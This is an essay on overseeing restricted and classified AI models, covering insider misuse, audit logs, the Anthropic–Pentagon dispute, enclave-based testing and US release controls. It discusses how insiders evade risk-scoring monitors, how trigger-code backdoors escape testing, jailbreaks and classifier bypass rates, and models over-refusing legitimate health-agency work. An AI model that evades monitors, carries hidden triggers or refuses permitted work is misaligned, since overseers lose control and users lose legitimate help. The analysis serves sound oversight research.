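People with access to secret databases have long looked up things they had no legitimate reason to see. In 2013, the inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told a senator of 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse over roughly ten years. In one, a man searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access.

Training a model on the data makes this kind of browsing harder to detect, because the log shows only the question and the answer, not the reports the answer drew on. A reviewer would notice an Iraq analyst asking about Chinese missiles, but might not notice that an answer about ships in the Persian Gulf included a detail from another compartment.

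Surveillance is a more serious danger because a model can replace people who might have objected. Suppose an official wants profiles of 10,000 critics, and each profile takes an analyst a day. Fifty analysts would need 200 working days. With a model, three people might finish in a week. If each person involved has a 2 percent chance of reporting the project, independently of the others:

chance that someone reports it, with 50 people = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

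chance that someone reports it, with 3 people = 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6 percent

The 2 percent is invented, and an official could pick three especially loyal people, which would make the second figure lower still.

An insider can also use a model for commercial advantage. Someone at a drug company might ask a model trained on several companies' data which of a rival's compounds look weak, then trade the rival's shares. Her questions could pass for ordinary research. The evidence would be in her trading records, which the model's operator doesn't have.

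Finally, an insider may have a version of the model with its refusals removed. A refusal can stop an approved user from doing harm even if nobody reads the log. But agencies have good reasons to want fewer refusals, because models also refuse legitimate work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

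A model version that helps every epidemiologist will also help one who wants to cause harm. An operator that removes refusals should therefore add other checks, such as limiting access to fewer users or requiring a second person to approve the riskiest requests. It could also keep the ordinary version as the default and provide the version without refusals only for particular tasks.

### Keeping a log that an overseer can use

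For each question, a useful log records who asked it, when and for what task, the model version and adapters used, the full text of the question and answer, and any documents the system fetched.

The agency's reviewers cannot read every question. Suppose analysts ask 4,000 questions a day and reviewers read a random 1 percent, or 40. If an analyst asks 20 improper questions, there is only an 18 percent chance that reviewers will read even one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). Software that scores each question for risk can help a great deal. If 4 of the day's questions are improper, and the software flags three of those and 1 percent of the rest, reviewers would read about 43 questions that day and find three improper ones. If they instead read 43 questions a day at random, they would find an improper one about every 23 days.

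A careful insider may learn what the software flags and word questions to avoid detection, so reviewers should also read a random sample of questions.

The reviewers are themselves a security risk, because someone who reads questions and answers from all ten compartments has wider access than any analyst. The agency can limit each reviewer to a few compartments and log what they read, but someone then has to check the log.

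An overseer also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. One method uses a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Any change to the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* and the fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

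Every evening the agency sends the latest fingerprint to an inspector. If someone later rewrites entry 500, every fingerprint from that entry on will change and the last one will no longer match the inspector's copy. The inspector can hold these fingerprints without clearance to read any of the entries.

This reveals changes to the log but not questions that were never recorded. To check for those, the inspector could have a cleared assistant ask the model some questions without warning, and later confirm that they appear in the log.

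### Who can oversee a restricted model

An overseer needs the logs, a way to test the model, knowledge of what it was trained on, and the power to stop its use. For a classified model, usually only the operator has most of these. Everyone else depends on what the operator is willing or obliged to share.

| Overseer | What it can contribute | What secrecy takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Logs, tests, power to stop use | Any outside check on its own conduct |
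| Developer | Knowledge of how it trained the original model | Sight of how the customer uses it |
| Inspector general | Interviews and files from inside the agency | Some investigations, if the head of the department blocks them |
| Legislature | Classified hearings, control of the budget | Public debate, and help from staff without clearance |
| Court | Orders to disclose evidence or stop a practice | Cases from people who can't prove that a secret system affected them |
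| Data protection authority | Inspections of how an organisation uses personal data | Powers that national security exemptions remove |
| Whistleblower | First-hand knowledge | Most of the people they could lawfully tell |

US law lets the defence secretary stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, including intelligence and operational plans. The inspector general must then inform Congress, which makes a block harder to hide. But presidents can dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did in January 2025 with the Pentagon's and more than a dozen from other departments.

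Courts generally hear only people who can show that they have suffered harm or are about to. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the plaintiffs, who included journalists and human rights groups, could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to. Someone whom an agency had profiled with a secret model would have the same difficulty.

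Several AI laws exempt national security. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. The White House's 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI exclude national security systems. British data protection law allows exemptions from many of the regulator's powers where national security requires them.

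The EU AI Act's exemption depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who built it. If a police force used a military model for ordinary criminal cases, the Act could apply to that use. Hospitals and companies mostly remain answerable to outside authorities, so doctors could ask NHS England to refer Foresight to a regulator. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than classification, because an auditor can usually get access by signing a confidentiality agreement.

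Of the 20 methods Ansari reviewed, 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products, but they are ready only if the model's operator cooperates.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best public evidence on overseeing military AI comes from a lawsuit about a general-purpose model that the military used on classified data. The military had not trained the model on that data, because the Pentagon was still only planning such training when the dispute began.

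From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new version without Anthropic's supervision. Once they deployed it, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down. These facts come largely from Anthropic's witnesses, but the government did not rebut them.

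Anthropic's main control was a usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It was purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

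Matters got worse after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026. Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid, and its need to ask shows how little it could see of the model's use. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he feared that a refusal or some other safeguard could put troops at risk in a future operation.

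On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

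The Pentagon's strongest point is that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. Such calls would be unworkable in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argues for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

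"All lawful uses" is a reasonable standard if somebody independent can check what is lawful. When the uses are secret, that judgement falls mostly to the Pentagon's own lawyers. Anthropic's restrictions did not solve this problem, because Anthropic could not have detected a violation either. But if the Pentagon had violated them, an inspector general or a whistleblower could have pointed to a clear promise it had broken.

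The courts have so far disagreed. Because the Pentagon used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, the company sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had no reasonable basis for thinking it would sabotage its models. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the restrictions built into Claude and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

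The rulings are partly compatible on the facts. As the California court found, Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery. But its earlier training still affects what the model refuses to do, which seems closer to the appeals court's concern.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the California ruling remains in effect.

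The dispute also shows that the power to stop using a model is less useful without a replacement. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and in September it was still moving the last of its classified AI work to other models. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake. An inspector who found a serious fault in a model with no replacement ready might have to let people keep using it for months.

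### What the contracts reveal

Most of what the public knows about the military's AI contracts comes from lawsuits and anonymous officials. The Intercept successfully sued for contracts signed in July 2025 but did not obtain them until September 2026, 14 months later. Only one of these contracts, OpenAI's, covers work on classified networks. Biddle reports that The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

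In one document, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this. OpenAI says the text was an early draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase when OpenAI objected. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

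The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, but it is unclear whether OpenAI agreed. The phrase also does not specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. The Pentagon might have meant mistaken refusals like those at the Centers for Disease Control, or refusals that would have stopped a soldier from doing something illegal. An overseer would need to see the model's refusals before and after the change, with the prompts that caused them.

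A contract can also forbid particular uses. In May 2026 officials told The New York Times that Anthropic and the government were completing a classified contract for the NSA. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the story, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, the contract would bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data and would omit the phrase "any lawful use". Officials said the agencies were comfortable with the limit on Americans' data because the law already restricts their collection of intelligence on Americans. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

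This is close to one of the two limits that the Pentagon had refused, which suggests that such limits need not prevent intelligence work. The limit's effect depends on the details, though. When the NSA intercepts a foreigner's emails, it also collects the messages of any American who wrote to him. The contract is classified, so the public can't find out whether it counts those messages as Americans' data. Even if the wording is strict, someone with access to the logs would have to check that analysts follow it.

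Employees can draw attention to a contract they object to. Ma reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March over its deal with the Pentagon. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her resignation made the terms of the deal a public issue, but a supplier's former employees usually can't say how the customer has used the model.

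### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026 a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon's targeting platform ran Claude at the time. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said in June he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He added that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

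His ignorance is consistent with the court's findings about what Anthropic can see. It also means he based his assurance about the policies on how the system is supposed to work, not on a record of what happened that day.

A human decision is a meaningful safeguard only if the person has the time and information to disagree. The platform helped US forces strike about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working at once, so each review could have taken longer than that. If 50 officers shared the decisions equally, each would have had about 72 minutes per target. An investigator would need to know how long the officer responsible for Minab spent on the decision, what the software showed, and how often officers rejected its suggestions.

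Pentagon investigators may already know what role AI played in the strike on an Iranian school. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but a related intelligence review was delayed, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon still had not published them in late October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. The same article cited a Bloomberg report that Maven, the targeting platform, had recommended the school as a target.

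If that report is correct, the recommendation could have come from Claude, from another part of Maven or from an outdated entry in a database. These faults would need different remedies. To tell them apart, investigators could give the same version of the model the same inputs and see whether it makes the same recommendation. They would have to do this many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The Pentagon has since moved Maven to other companies' models, so this test is possible only if someone kept the old version and the logs.

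### Testing a secret model with secret questions

An outsider who wants to test a restricted model often has secrets too. A nuclear weapons laboratory can't give a company its list of dangerous questions, because the list itself would help someone build a weapon, and the company doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. There are three main ways to handle this.

The simplest way to oversee such a model is to give evaluators security clearances, so that they can see both the model and the test. They can follow up on strange answers and read the training data, which matters because a test can contain the same errors as the model. If an agency trains a model on reports from an informant who lied, and draws the test questions from those same reports, the model will score well by repeating the lies. A cleared evaluator could discover this and write questions about later events instead.

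Getting security clearances for evaluators is slow and can compromise their independence. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance. If an agency can withdraw an evaluator's clearance, the evaluator has a reason not to annoy it. A separate body could employ the evaluators and give them the right to report to a legislature's intelligence committee, even if the public never sees the results.

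The second way is for the government to run the test and tell the company only what it needs to know. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a top secret environment in 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Neither side has published the detailed results. The work did lead to software that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, which Anthropic built using a list of warning signs that the agency could share without revealing secrets. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the software was 96 percent accurate in early tests.

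In that case the tester was trying to prevent harm by the public. When the Pentagon tests a model for its own use, it has less reason to look for ways its own staff could misuse the model. A different agency should run those tests.

Government tests are also poor at finding hidden sabotage. Michael worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model". Suppose someone trained a model to fail whenever a prompt contained a particular ten-digit code. There are 10 billion such codes, so a million tests with different codes would have only a 0.01 percent chance of including the right one. This weakness applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

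The third way is a secure enclave, which uses confidential computing to keep each side's secrets from the other:

1. Both sides inspect the testing software and agree on what it may reveal.
2. The company sends its model in encrypted form, and the laboratory does the same with its questions.
3. The enclave proves to both sides that it is running the approved software, and they send it their keys.
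4. The software asks the questions and marks the answers.
5. It releases the score and deletes everything else.

The score itself reveals a little about the test questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, the total can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. Publishing the result for each question would reveal up to 1,000 bits. A company could also learn about the questions by submitting many slightly different models and comparing their scores, so the two sides should limit the number of attempts.

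The enclave can also release a fingerprint of the weights. An inspector can compare it with the fingerprint of the model in daily use to check that the agency deployed the same model it tested. The adapters and safeguards need fingerprints too, because changing either can change what the model will do.

The nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a similar prototype in 2025 and used it to run standard tests on Llama 3.1. These pilots showed that the method works with public models and questions, but not that it would protect a leading model from a government with physical access to the machine.

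Enclaves work well for tests that a program can score, such as multiple-choice questions or attempts to extract planted codes. They are much less useful for judging whether a long intelligence assessment is misleading. A program might give the assessment a low score, but someone with clearance would have to read it to find out why.

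## Who decides which models and abilities are restricted

A data owner can usually decide who may use a model trained on its data, but if a dangerous ability comes from public data, the developer decides unless a research funder or the state intervenes. In June 2026 the US government intervened, and Anthropic had to withdraw two general-purpose models for almost three weeks. The government was worried about the models' hacking ability, regardless of what data it came from. This is still the nearest precedent for a state deciding who may use a model because of what it can do. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would have an independent board make these decisions.

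### What each candidate brings to the decision

| Candidate | Legal power | Knowledge | Interests | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Contracts, trade-secret law | What the data contains | Keeping its secrets, or selling them | Courts, and sometimes the people in the records |
| Developer | Can refuse to supply the model | How it trained and tested the model | Sales, reputation, a lead over rivals | Shareholders and customers |
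| Research funder | Conditions on grants | The projects it pays for | Productive research | Government or donors |
| Independent board | Whatever a legislature gives it | Its members' expertise | Few of its own, if chosen well | The legislature and an appeal body |
| State | Export controls, licensing, criminal law | Secret intelligence about threats | Security, and its own use of the models | Voters and courts, if they learn what it did |

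Data owners restrict who can use a model mainly through contracts. A drug company, for example, can let a developer train on its measurements on condition that only certain people use the model. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so if an approved user sells a copy to a rival, the company has no contract with the rival to enforce.

Trade-secret law partly fills this gap. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A court can order a rival that bought a model to stop using it if the rival knew, or should have known, that the seller had no right to pass it on. The requirement to take reasonable measures also gives companies a legal reason to control access, because a company that let all its staff download a model's weights might struggle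 to persuade a court that they were secret.

Trade secret law offers almost no protection against dangerous abilities, because it allows independent discovery. If another company runs its own experiments and trains an equally good model, the first company has no claim. This rule makes sense for commerce, but a second virus model is as dangerous as the first. An owner can also sell its secrets to anyone, unless another law forbids it.

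The developer knows the most about its model and can act immediately by delaying a release or closing accounts. But the developer earns money by selling the model, and its own employees judge whether the model is too dangerous. A developer also controls only its own models, so a cautious developer may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer.

A research funder can add conditions to its grants without waiting for a new law, as NIH did for models trained on its genomic records, but those conditions apply only to those it funds. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of NIH's biosafety guidelines for genetic engineering, which apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants. A company that funds its own pathogen research can ignore them.

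The state can set binding rules for everyone in its territory, and it may have secret information about who is trying to obtain a model. It is also a large user of the same models, so it may have reasons for controlling access that have little to do with safety.

### Information that is secret from its creation

The US already restricts one kind of dangerous knowledge regardless of who owns it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines a legal category called "Restricted Data", which is much narrower than restricted data in the general sense. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has seen it, and stays secret until the government removes it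 from the category. The Act requires officials to keep reviewing what they can release.

Ordinary classification, under Obama's executive order, covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. An official could use the order to classify a virus model built by an army laboratory, but not one that a university trained on public genomes with private money. A law like the Atomic Energy Act could restrict both models.

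The government tested the Act in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case about six months later because a Wisconsin newspaper had printed a letter containing similar information. No higher court decided whether the government may restrict what a private person works out from public sources.

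An AI model might one day assemble a weapon design from published physics, much as Morland did, but in minutes and for anyone who asked. The design would arguably be Restricted Data, although it is unclear who would be responsible for creating it.

The Act would work much less well for biology. Few people need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, so keeping the design secret does little harm to ordinary research. But vaccine designers need many of the same facts about viruses that someone planning an attack would need. The government also ran the laboratories that produced most of the early nuclear secrets, whereas universities and companies produce many of today's pathogen datasets and nearly all AI models. A law that made dangerous virology secret from the moment of its creation could forbid thousands of scientists from discussing their own discoveries.

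### The executive order and the export directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary programme for developers. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get access before the public does, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

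This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue if the government took 40 days.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Parts of the NSA reportedly lost access too, ten days after an earlier order had put the agency's director in charge of judging such models.

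The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible".

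On 14 June a group of security experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It drew nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The experts thought the directive could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

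On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

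### Whether the directive was justified

The government had a serious reason to act. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Anthropic in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. If a jailbreak turned the public model into the restricted one, any delay would have given those services more time to use it.

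A senior official also complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company did not take seriously the request to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The two sides disagree about a checkable technical question. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique only got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested, including the Chinese model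 Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

These tests come from the company with the most to lose, but they are specific. Anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them, though the report does not appear to be public. The tests are good evidence that the examples in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the same technique could not have given them something worse.

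Anthropic's solution was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique more than 99 percent of the time. If the rate were exactly 99 percent and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the responses that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that no model is likely to resist every jailbreak. Whoever decides whether a model may be released therefore has to choose an acceptable failure rate, or a level of harm below which failures don't matter, and the government has published neither.

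This lack of a standard is the critics' best argument. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds and came after customers had started using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a law that sets out a fair and open process. Axios reported in late June that OpenAI also wanted a settled procedure instead of case-by-case decisions.

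The directive's legal basis is doubtful as well. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies, and an expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before. Other experts they interviewed said that export rules do not control hosted access, which is the only access Fable's users have. The government could respond that a foreign spy doesn't need the weights to benefit from the model, which is a good argument for changing the law but doesn't show that the existing law covers hosted access. Anthropic complied and the controls ended within three weeks, so no court seems to have ruled on the question.

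The government needs some power to act within hours, because a dangerous model can do a lot of damage during a committee review. That power would be easier to defend if officials had to give written reasons immediately and justify them to a judge within days. Anthropic says the letter it received contained no specific details of the security concern.

### The unpublished framework

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to give everyone access. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

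In the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that such requests are voluntary in name only. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that the president now controls the release of powerful models with no law from Congress and almost no public rules.

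The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies take part in the government's review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with limited access and detailed logs of who uses it.

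Companies also do not know how to become a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, but that nobody outside the administration understands the rules. It is unclear whether foreign governments can qualify.

Early access is valuable even to companies outside the security industry. Suppose a developer releases a better model every 60 days and gives each one to its partners 30 days early. The partners would have a better model than their competitors half the time. A partner bank could fix its software before attackers got the model, which is the purpose of early access, but it could also use the model to trade shares.

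In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the tests (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). A voluntary programme may not give the agency that much access. The NSA has a good reason to want it, since it can't judge the danger of a model it has never tested. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it could use a model that finds unknown flaws as a weapon. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

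The framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, listed basic facts that remained unknown, such as which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a company in the programme may share its models with other governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

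The government could publish the required score, the conditions for becoming a partner and the complaints process while keeping the test questions secret. If it published the exact questions, a developer could train its model to fail them, and the hacking tasks might give attackers ideas.

### The proposed Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create a Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules for their Biosecurity Data Levels. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They base the proposal on four principles drawn from the successes and failures of earlier research rules.

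The rules should be objective enough that similar cases are treated the same way. Under US policies on dangerous research, scientists have had to judge whether they can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious, and two careful people can easily disagree. A better rule would specify which virus families and experimentally measured traits it covers, and how much data triggers controls.

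The current proposal doesn't yet meet this standard. Its definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, which is nearly the same phrase. Replacing it with something more exact is the hardest part of the work, and the Board would still have to do it.

The second principle is that the arbiter should be neutral, neither hostile to scientists nor their patron. NIH has run many oversight schemes for research it also funds, and has left much of the checking to committees at the institutions doing the work. This arrangement protects scientists from political interference, but the people in charge may be too close to the research to judge its risks.

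The third principle is a guaranteed deadline for each decision and a right to appeal to an independent body. Scientists who ask NIH for genomic data often lack these protections. The last principle is that the rules should cover everyone, including companies that take no public money.

Under the proposal, scientists would classify their data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. A local or regional committee would check each classification by a fixed date, and the Board would review only the more worrying types of experiment. Congress would pay for a shared trusted research environment so that small laboratories could afford to comply.

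The four principles apply to the other candidates as follows, with the 2026 framework standing for the state:

| Who decides | Objective rules | Neutral arbiter | Deadlines and appeal | Covers private researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | If the contract is clear | No | If the contract includes them | Only those who use its data |
| Developer | Only if it publishes criteria | No | Rarely | Only users of its own models |
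| Research funder | Possible, but often vague in practice | No, since it pays for the work | Often missing at NIH | Only those it funds |
| Pathogen Data Board | Intended, but not yet written | Intended | Yes | Yes |
| US framework of 2026 | None published | Doubtful | A 30-day limit, but no enforceable right | Only closed models, if the developer agrees |

The June directive does worse than the framework on three of the four criteria. It had no published threshold. The government that issued it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude, so even an honest decision was bound to look like retaliation. It took effect immediately, with no stated review date. On coverage, the directive was binding, unlike the framework, but it applied to only two models from one company. According to Anthropic, at least eight others could do what had caused the alarm.

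A right of appeal is good practice, and the US Constitution may also require it. American courts are suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish, and generally require a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A legislature that followed the third principle would already provide much of this protection.

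The Board would decide about data, so it would have had no say over Fable 5. A similar body for general-purpose models would have a harder task than listing virus families, as the Board can, because nobody can list in advance everything a general model may learn to do. Such a body would have to test finished models and update its thresholds as public models improved.

### Objections to having a gatekeeper

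Scientists' main fear is delay. A guaranteed deadline helps, but the rules must also specify what happens when the Board misses it. Treating silence as approval would let an overworked Board release dangerous data by accident, while treating it as refusal would make the deadline worthless to the scientist. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say which they want. One solution would be to approve overdue requests automatically at levels 1 and 2 and send those at levels 3 and 4 to the appeal body. That body would probably have few cases, since the top two levels may affect only a few dozen laboratories.

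Another objection is that large companies will write the rules. After the directive, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, and the government had published nothing comparable. But if regulators adopted the scale, the largest developers would have defined what counts as a dangerous fault in their own products.

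Smaller companies have had little chance to influence the federal framework. The White House held meetings about it with selected companies, and Axios reported that uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained. Many developers of less advanced models will probably fall outside it, which spares them the cost of a review but could also exclude them from the discussions that decide who gets early access.

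The objection about foreign competitors is stronger for general-purpose models than for specialised ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The federal framework does nothing about those companies, since it leaves out open models and depends on developers' cooperation. Joseph Hoefer, who advises companies on AI policy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models.

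If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone barred from Fable could have used a Chinese model for the tasks in Amazon's report. The directive would then have deprived defenders of a useful tool without taking anything away from attackers. But a foreign developer can't use public data to reproduce a model trained on secret reports or unpublished laboratory measurements, so restricting such a model offers some protection even if no other country does the same. That protection weakens as other countries produce similar data, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues think their scheme can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts it. They suggest that NIH and its foreign equivalents begin with rules for their own grantees if legislatures are slow to act.

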